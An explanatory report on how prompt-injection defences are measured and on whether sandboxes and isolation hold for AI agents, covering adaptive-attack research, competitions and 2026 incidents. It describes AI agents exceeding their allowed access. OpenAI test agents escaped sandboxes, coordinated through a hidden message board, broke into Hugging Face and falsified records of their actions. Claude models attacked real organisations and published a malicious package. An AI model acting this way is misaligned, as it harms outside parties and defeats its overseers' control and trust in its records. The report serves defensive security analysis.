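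Every attack repeated the same four steps: propose some texts, score them against the defended system, select the best and update the search. The researchers used the first method, which relied on gradients, only against RPO. The second was a reinforcement-learning attacker that had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, with training between sessions. The third was an evolutionary search in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded the results from 1 to 10. This search kept a varied pool of the best texts and ran for up to 800 queries. The fourth method was a competition for human attackers.

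AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the two simplest prompting defences. The evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and it raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every tested case against StruQ, Circuit Breakers and Data Sentinel, and in 98% of cases against RPO. MELON let through 76% of attacks when the search had no information about it, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

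The results also depended on the model behind the defence. The table shows, for two of the four models tested, the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
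| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The adaptive search beat the undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of the scenarios, but a company that tested the model only with the fixed attacks would have concluded that it needed no defence. Spotlighting lowered the adaptive search's success rate to 47%, so Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness is too strong for this model. However, an attacker who succeeds in almost half of all scenarios is still a serious threat.

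More than 500 people entered the human competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which defence, if any, they faced. The researchers report that participants beat every challenge. People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. But the best participant who attempted all 29 still did slightly better than the search, with 75%.

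The competition also shows how much a success rate depends on the attackers. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. A filter that blocks suspicious text is unlikely to help an attacker, so the higher rate is probably due to who took part and how they attacked.

The researchers assumed attackers with ample computing power and did not study how much each attack would cost. They also left out CaMeL and similar systems, because their fixed plans would have defeated the attacks in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a model to recognise or resist attacks, but not against separation.

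Fixed benchmarks can also make a weak defence look perfect. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, had a language model remove suspicious instructions from everything an agent's tools returned. This simple filter reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 58% to zero with GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that the benchmarks needed stronger attacks. They also found programming errors and flawed scoring in the benchmarks. Agent Security Bench, for example, counts every call to an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool does something harmless.

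### Web agents and harmless-looking pop-ups

The same problem affects agents that read web pages as images. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages in the style of ten real websites. Each page showed an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. The pop-up's button led to a fake login form, a request for permissions or a malicious download, but the screen did not show the destination.

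The researchers tested agents that see only screenshots and agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. An adaptive attacker received a description of the defence and its reactions, and had up to ten tries to revise the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance. The researchers then ran the agent on the chosen page three more times. Averaged across the defences, the attacker achieved its final goal in about 92% of these runs for both types of agent.

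The attacks reached most of that figure without adaptation. The unrevised pages succeeded in about 80% of runs on average, and most defences did no better than no defence. Several of the same defences had cut the success rate of attacks from an older benchmark to nearly zero, but that benchmark's pop-ups openly stated the malicious task. In this case, a fixed attack was enough to reveal the defences' weakness once it was more realistic.

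Adaptation mattered most for the few defences that had seemed to work. SnapGuard, which analyses screenshots, held the original attacks to a 15.9% success rate on agents with page data, but the revised attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time. Nearly all of its original alarms came from a check of the image's complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots had triggered by accident. The borders were unrelated to the danger, so an attacker could avoid these alarms by changing the background.

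Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. It then stopped all the original attacks, but it also flagged 39–77% of similar but harmless pop-ups, up from 1%. This detector would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only successful attacks.

All these agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model on which the pop-ups usually worked even without adaptation, so the 92% figure does not apply to the strongest commercial agents. The same attacks also worked on two other open models, with average success rates of 84–95%.

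### What public competitions measure

Competitions attract a wider range of attackers than any laboratory employs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. They caused over 62,000 policy violations, about one for every 29 attempts. When the organisers tested a selection of these attacks, most models committed nearly every type of violation within ten queries.

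A later competition tested only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

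Opus 4.5 looks much less secure when the results are counted by scenario. Participants successfully attacked it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The 0.5% success rate per attempt is the relevant figure for a user who faces one random attempt, but a company with a workflow like one of those 13 has to assume that a determined attacker will succeed.

The number of successful attacks on each model also grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If participants had been running out of working ideas, the growth should have slowed.

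One attack template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against the other models, but none of those that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Passing a test that uses only attacks collected from weak models is therefore very little evidence that a strong model is secure.

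Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in live use. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. However, they could not continue an attack over several turns. Effort also varied across models and scenarios, and a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

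If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, this gives about 9.5%. But for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported about 0.1% for a single attempt and only 5–6% for 100 adaptive attempts.

Differences between scenarios can explain a figure below 9.5%. Suppose the model is vulnerable in 8% of scenarios, where each attempt succeeds 1.25% of the time, and completely safe in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.08 × 1.25% = 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has a 72% chance of success in each vulnerable scenario and none elsewhere, or 5.7% overall. No number of attempts could raise the total above 8%. These numbers are invented, but for any given average, variation between scenarios always lowers the expected success rate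 of repeated independent attempts.

Adaptation raises the figure, because an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The published rate combines both effects without showing how large either is. Rounding adds uncertainty, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.05% would also round to 0.1%, and by itself would give about 5% after 100 independent attempts.

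The gap is clearer for some other models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results for 1, 10 and 100 strong attacks. The table's last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
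| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Rounding cannot explain why Opus 4.5 resisted all 100 attempts in 37% of cases, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. The retailer needs to know whether its support mailbox resembles the hard scenarios or the easy ones, and it can't learn that from an average.

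The rows also come from different tests. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the last two use a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It replaced one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. On the newer benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Anthropic's Mythos 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences are large enough to matter to a buyer, although Anthropic published the comparison and helped develop the benchmark.

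Buyers often cannot make such comparisons from the developers' documents. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's document for Opus 4.8 showed how attack success rates grew with repeated attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks. Google's document for Gemini 3 gave no injection results.

### What 300 clean runs prove

An agent that passes every run of a test may still fail at a low rate, so statisticians calculate the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result. An agent that leaks in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so the retailer's 300 clean runs support an upper bound of just under 1% at 95% confidence. For *n* clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, so the retailer would need about 3,000 clean runs to support a bound of 0.1%. The same approximation gives about 2.3% for Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios, if they count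 as independent samples of what the agent will meet.

The retailer's result is compatible with a success rate as high as 1%. At that rate, 2,000 malicious e-mails would produce about 20 leaks.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. The retailer ran the original delivery-note attack and its variants. If all of them use the same basic trick, 300 runs may provide little more information than a few dozen, because whatever blocks one variant probably blocks the others. The result gives no bound for an attack that uses a different trick, such as a false record of an earlier approval.

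Testing an agent on a random sample of injections estimates their average success rate, which can be very low even if a few of them always work. Suppose one in every 10,000 plausible injections works every time and the rest always fail. A random sample of 300 would miss all the working ones about 97% of the time, and the retailer would record a perfect score. A real attacker, however, can search for a working injection or copy one from someone else, then use it against every company with the same weakness.

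### What tests are still good for

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. When the retailer's tester received another customer's address, she proved, without any statistical assumption, that the assistant could leak it. Engineers could then repair that fault. Testing is useful for finding such faults even if the attack success rate is not an accurate forecast. Gavish writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", so Google's case for continuous testing does not depend on proving Workspace secure.

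Tests can also compare versions, provided that both face equally strong attacks. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That suggests a real improvement, but the comparison favours the newer model because the collection included attacks chosen for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro and none chosen for beating Gemini 3 Pro. A fairer test would give attackers the same time and number of queries to develop new attacks on each model. The Gemini team did this and found that testing with old attacks greatly overstated the benefit of training.

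A defence that eventually fails may still force an attacker to make more attempts. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search against Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. Against GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the median from 58 to 110. Such increases hardly matter to someone who can practise on a private copy of the agent, but they matter more if every attempt is an e-mail to a monitored mailbox, because 46 strange messages give the retailer many more chances to notice the attack than 13. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

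### Attacks in the wild and the missing link to harm

A test estimates the chance that an attack will succeed. The number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try:

expected successes = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt

Researchers have begun to measure attempted attacks by searching public text for prompt injections. Google scanned Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2–3 billion web pages a month. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or search results, or instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, mostly with simple methods that Google thought unlikely to work. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers.

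According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint ran a similar search and, like Google, found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But it saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) provides the most precise count so far. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub for text that people cannot see on the page but agents receive. They checked the final results by hand and found 2,281 hidden messages addressed to AI agents. Two-thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one per 3.3 million items searched.

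More than half of those few attacks targeted the agents that a project's maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated checks. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project. In July 2026, for instance, someone hid instructions in a bug report for Google's Gemini CLI, telling the project's agent for finding duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place where a later step could expose it. The study does not report that any agent obeyed.

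Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None of the attacks worked once the researchers removed hidden comments from the text the agent reads. But attackers could put their instructions in visible text instead, and the study did not search for visible instructions.

All these counts are probably too low. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), another study of web pages, describes its result as a lower bound. Its text search misses instructions inside images, and a website can show an injection to AI agents while serving harmless text to everyone else. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and none of these searches covers private e-mail, where the retailer's assistant works.

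Average attack rates are a poor guide to any one company's risk. If the GitHub rate applied to a mailbox that receives 200 messages a day, the retailer could expect one attack every 45 years. But an attacker who wants the retailer's customer database will write to the company directly, as often as necessary.

The larger gap in the evidence is how often attempted injections cause harm. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* measures whether injected text changes a model's output, but not whether an agent would then act on it. To connect test scores with harm, developers would have to report how many injections reached their live agents, how many succeeded and what damage followed. They could then check whether attacks by similar attackers succeed less often against models with better scores. The injections that matter most are the ones filters miss, so investigators would also need to examine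 a random sample of ordinary sessions. They could not rely on user complaints to find these injections, because a successful attack can leave no trace in the agent's reply.

A company could also give a new defence to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the number of compromises in the two groups. This would give the most direct evidence, but it would be hard to collect because attacks are rare. With one attack in 3.3 million items and a 19% success rate, an unprotected group would have to process about 17 million items, on average, for each compromise.

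## Do isolation boundaries hold in practice?

A company that relies on isolation doesn't need to know how often injections succeed, as long as the boundary limits what a hijacked agent can do. Several boundaries failed in 2026. Agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems, and researchers found ways around the sandboxes of four popular coding tools.

Specialists disagree about what these failures mean, and some blame poorly built sandboxes. In the TechRadar opinion piece on the sandbox taxonomy, Coder's chief executive calls the escape from OpenAI's sandbox a "red herring" because so many sandboxes are easy to escape, and he expects that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. Willison (2026) quotes a similar comment from the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes an open model from 2025 could break out of a sandbox like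 OpenAI's if given the right tools.

Others think that capable agents will find gaps in any boundary that leaves them useful. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who had GPT 5.6-Cyber try to escape from an off-the-shelf virtual machine. It succeeded often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The tester blames the amount of code that an agent inside the machine can probe, which grows with every feature, even a display.

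If the problem is how boundaries are built, careful engineers can solve it with existing tools, but if it is what models can do, a boundary that holds today may fail against next year's model. In the cases below, the fault lay in a standard component such as a hypervisor, software that a company wrote around it, a setting, or a missing limit. These differences help to decide between the two explanations.

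### Failures in Anthropic's products

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of flaws in Claude Code, three of which let a stranger's code run before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code asks whether to trust a project folder when a developer first opens it, but it used to read the project's settings before asking. Those settings can define hooks that run automatically, so a developer who downloaded a project only to review a proposed change could set off an attacker's script.

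No rule stopped a folder's contents from taking effect before the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by waiting to read project settings until the user accepts the folder as trusted. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

Claude Cowork had a different gap. Its network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's service, because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher reported that an attacker could exploit this with a file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

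Nothing checked whose account received the upload. Anthropic added a proxy that blocks requests to its service unless they carry that virtual machine's own session token. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to tamper with the proxy.

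Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of the phishing exercise, but this did not show a boundary failing, because no limits on file access or outgoing connections were in place to stop it. Anthropic does not report that it has since made either limit a default.

After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team then added a unique marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

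Anthropic concludes that the hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's filters have been reliable across its products, while the parts it built itself have failed. Developers of the standard components have had years to fix the flaws that attackers found.

### Coding tools that trust the agent's files

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven ways to escape the sandboxes of the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They work for Pillar Security, whose chief executive, Ziv Karliner, wrote in an SC Media column that the company presented the seven cases at the 2026 Black Hat security conference.

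In almost every case, the agent wrote a file it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it, so the agent did not have to attack the sandbox itself. Code editors contain many such programs. One extension looks for a copy of Python in the project and starts it, another scans the project's history, and others run whatever tasks the project's settings define.

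| Product | What the boundary did not cover | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A program file in the project that an extension later ran | Fixed |
| Cursor | Version-control settings stored under an unexpected name | Fixed |
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project folder | Fixed |
| Antigravity | A task file that the editor later ran | Google downgraded the report |
| Antigravity | System features missing from a list of bans | Google downgraded the report |
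| Codex | Side effects of a command that looked read-only | Fixed, with a reward |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | A privileged background service within the agent's reach | Fixed |

The first four rows show how hard it is to isolate a project folder. NVIDIA's mandatory ban on changes to configuration files would have helped with some of them, but it would not have covered the Python program in the first row, which is not a configuration file. A ban that recognises files by name would also have missed the settings in the second row. Anthropic warns of a related problem in Cowork, where a shortcut inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to find the shortcut's target before checking whether the agent may access it.

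The faults in the fifth and sixth rows both come from relying on lists of what to ban or allow. A sandbox that allows everything except certain banned features fails if its designers forget to ban a dangerous one, which is easy to do because an operating system has so many features. A list of safe commands fails if the software checks a command's name but not what its options make it do. Willison describes the same weakness in Snowflake's Cortex agent, where an attacker could hide a download inside a command that the agent could run without approval, a flaw Snowflake has fixed.

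The background service in the last row manages containers for developers and has wide powers over the computer. An agent that can send requests to the service can use it to do things that the sandbox stops the agent from doing directly. The service is another confused deputy, although it is an ordinary program rather than a language model.

Google considered the two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a malicious project. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that the other vendors released patches. Pillar sells software that watches for this kind of handover between programs, so it benefits from concern about these flaws, but the vendors' fixes confirm that most of them were real. The researchers do not report how often the attacks succeeded or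 whether anyone had used them against a real victim.

Karliner concludes that companies must follow an agent's output to every program that acts on it. Suppose the retailer's assistant exports a weekly list of returns, and an employee opens it in a spreadsheet program that executes formulas. A customer who gets a formula into the list can run it on the employee's computer, even though the assistant never left its virtual machine.

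### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The year's largest known failure happened while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that stop its public models from carrying out attacks. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI ran internally and that could fetch packages from the internet.

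OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the escape to training runs in May. An agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory, the package service, asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and added their own, so the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them contact outside addresses through Artifactory. One OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access around this time, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know about the message board.

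On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. By then agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and on 4 July their traffic brought it down. OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the login the sandboxes shared, blocked the route to administrator rights and rebuilt the server. Testing resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet again, and they soon set up a new message board.

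The agents persisted because they were stuck on very hard tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of these may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have made the main model more inclined to look for a way around a task than to give up.

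Outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined the agents' behaviour during the week of the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own task but might produce information for the other agents.

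OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions to the tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly sought information about the automatic scorer. Many agents could already work out the flag, but in their written reasoning they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

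The agents found Hugging Face users' passwords and keys on the open internet and combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke further into OpenAI's research systems. They gained administrator rights over a cluster of servers there and reached the service that stores OpenAI's cloud secrets. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

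On 9 July an agent took over the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, a shared service that had more access than the sandboxes it served and no boundary to limit it.

Some of the flaws in Artifactory were previously unknown, so no patch existed. But the agents that broke into OpenAI's cluster used a published flaw in the Linux kernel. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the server in July without installing the patch, which had been out for weeks.

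OpenAI discovered all this late. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after a further alarm. Its staff then disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. It requires virtual machines for high-risk code and controls their network access separately at the sandbox and the cluster. It is also building tools that use its models to attack these boundaries regularly. A monitoring system now reads the written reasoning of capable models during training and tests that involve tools. When it raises one of its most severe alarms, staff must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes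 that the alarm is false.

The two network layers reflect OpenAI's view that controls must be independent of one another. If an attack has to get past three controls, and the chances of passing them are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then with independent controls:

*P*(escape) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

If three independent controls each fail 5% of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. But suppose all three allow traffic to the same package service, and an attack on that service succeeds 5% of the time. The chance of escape is then at least 5%, 400 times as high, however good the controls are otherwise. Designers should therefore look for anything that all the controls allow.

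Wijk and colleagues also found that agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which is a problem for anyone investigating such an incident. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. A company therefore needs at least one record that the agent cannot reach. The researchers had only six days at OpenAI and covered mostly 7–13 July. They did not check OpenAI's account of the damage to its own systems, so outsiders must rely on the company for that part.

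### Tests that had internet access

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to figures quoted by Willison, this happened in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six affected the same organisation. The earliest incident took place in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months.

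Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during capture-the-flag exercises, a standard kind of hacking practice, without having to break out of an isolated environment. The testing company Irregular provided the environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude attacked one real company because it had the same name as the fictional target. The models needed only simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords and using services that required no login.

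In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install code. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, and the package sent some of the company's credentials back to Claude. Automated scanners had the package removed after about an hour.

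The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. According to CyberScoop, Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 noted that it seemed to be on the open internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, citing the system clock's year, 2026, as proof. An unreleased internal model, the newest of the three, stopped. Two of the three organisations had not detected the break-ins before Anthropic told them.

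The missing boundary was a block on outgoing connections, and somebody should have checked that it was in place before the first run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misconfiguration in the outside environment. The company paused its external cyber tests of unreleased models and wrote new rules for outside testers. It also moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

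Training can reduce this behaviour but has not removed it. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation and found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates Anthropic calls concerning. The models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

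In a case the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, researchers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model did not escape its sandbox and that the institute found no resulting harm. A sandbox cannot prevent misuse of a connection that its operators leave open. The test needed a narrower rule about which addresses the model could contact and what it could do there.

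Green adds that Google's Gemini attacked some websites, and that outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents on public sites. In another OpenAI incident, in September, an agent in a training run used the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up website addresses, to communicate with an outside chatbot. Nearly every networked program needs these look-ups, and a look-up can carry a short message, so an agent can still send short messages out if a rule blocks ordinary web traffic but allows DNS. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model.

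### Containing the test environment

These incidents expose a weakness in the case for adversarial testing. Testers remove the safeguards that protect the public to find out the worst a model could do. They are then running an unusually dangerous agent with fewer defences than the finished product has, often in an environment built just for that test.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, to measure how much the missing safeguards mattered. Restoring ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimates that its present monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI produced both results itself, and it tuned the monitoring knowing what had happened. Still, the results suggest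 that ordinary customers face a much lower risk of this behaviour than the July events might imply.

Anthropic had six affected runs out of 141,006. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 cyber tests would have about a 4% chance of seeing one such incident. The laboratories that test most thoroughly therefore have the greatest need for strong containment.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers tests of AI models' cyber abilities, especially where an agent can run code, hold credentials or use a network, or where testers have weakened its safeguards. It does not cover agents in ordinary use. It treats the test harness, including the controls, monitoring and working procedures around the model, as part of the security design, and warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's own safeguards. Anthropic's tests show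 why, since the only thing keeping Claude off the internet was a statement that it had no internet access.

The guidance asks organisations to do four things, each of which addresses a fault in the 2026 incidents:

- **Model the threats.** Testers should work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. For OpenAI this would have meant asking what an attacker could do with Artifactory.
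- **Limit permissions and use short-lived credentials.** OpenAI's sandboxes shared one login, and after the rebuild Artifactory issued access tokens to agents that were valid for a year.
- **Test the emergency shutdown.** Operators must be able to isolate a system or stop a test. OpenAI's staff had a reason to stop the run on 27 June and let it continue.
- **Learn from incidents.** Organisations should repair the flaws they find and use the lessons in later tests.

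An organisation that has practised a shutdown must still settle who should decide on one. The TechRadar piece proposes copying the American nuclear industry, where automatic controls at the reactor act first, staff on site act second, and a central body mainly audits them. OpenAI is moving toward this model by building software to end a test if nobody answers an alarm.

The retailer's tests are far less dangerous, but its replica needs a boundary too. If the replica used the real mail gateway, a successful test attack would send mail to a stranger. The retailer should connect the replica to a dummy gateway that stores messages without sending them, and give it credentials that the live systems reject. The invented customers should have addresses at a domain reserved for examples, because a made-up address can turn out to belong to someone. Before each large run, an engineer should try to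 reach the internet from inside the replica and confirm that the attempt fails.

### Which parts failed

The table sorts the cases by where the fault lay.

| Case | What let the agent through | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code settings | Project settings took effect before the user agreed | Custom software |
| Claude Cowork upload | The proxy checked the address but not the account | Custom software |
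| Phishing exercise | Readable credentials and an open network | Missing limits |
| Coding tools | Trusted programs ran the agent's files; lists had gaps | Custom software and settings |
| OpenAI, July | New flaws in a package service; an unpatched kernel | Standard components and settings |
| Anthropic's tests | An open internet connection | Settings |
| UK institute's test | Internet access that researchers had granted | Missing limits |
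| Virtual machine test | Flaws in the virtual machine software | Standard components |

Most rows in the table support the view that isolation fails because of how the boundaries are built. In the product cases, nobody had to defeat a hypervisor or a kernel, and the repairs were ordinary engineering. A later case, which Willison described on 31 October, fits the same pattern. ChatGPT shows small programs in a sandboxed frame on its web page, and Parameter Labs found an attack on it. The surrounding page did not adequately check messages from the frame, so once a user opened a shared link, an attacker could escape the frame and read the user's private data. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $5,000.

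Anthropic's claim that standard components hold is true of its own products but not of every case. Agents found several new flaws in Artifactory, which is standard software, though it was built to deliver packages and OpenAI was using it as part of a security boundary. The kernel was also a standard component, with a known flaw and an available patch. The virtual machine test, in which the agent attacked the isolation layer itself, is the clearest evidence that capability matters.

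Even there, the choice of component made a difference. According to comments beneath Schneier's post, the software in the first test included QEMU, a general-purpose program for running virtual machines. One of its maintainers replied that one flaw was in a feature he would like to retire, which only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 needed. Another reader quotes the tester as reporting that, in the stripped-down Firecracker, the agent found kernel flaws that froze the machine, but it could not escape. The tester adds that it might have escaped with more time. This is one person's experiment, with no reported number of attempts, so it suggests that smaller systems are harder to break but cannot show how long they will hold.

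Some custom software is also unavoidable. An agent needs some connection to the outside to do its job, and standard components do not come with rules for which account an upload should go to or which customer a record belongs to. Someone has to write those rules for each company. Well-tested components can make the isolation boundary strong, but the connections that make an agent useful depend on new code, which a capable agent can search for mistakes faster than a person could.

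Alternatives to isolation can fail too. In August 2026 the prompt-injection researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code's auto mode and reported success in 80% of attempts. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the automated reviewer blocked the command. According to Willison, Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, with limited network access and no credentials inside, and monitoring them.

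### Separate sandboxes and shared channels

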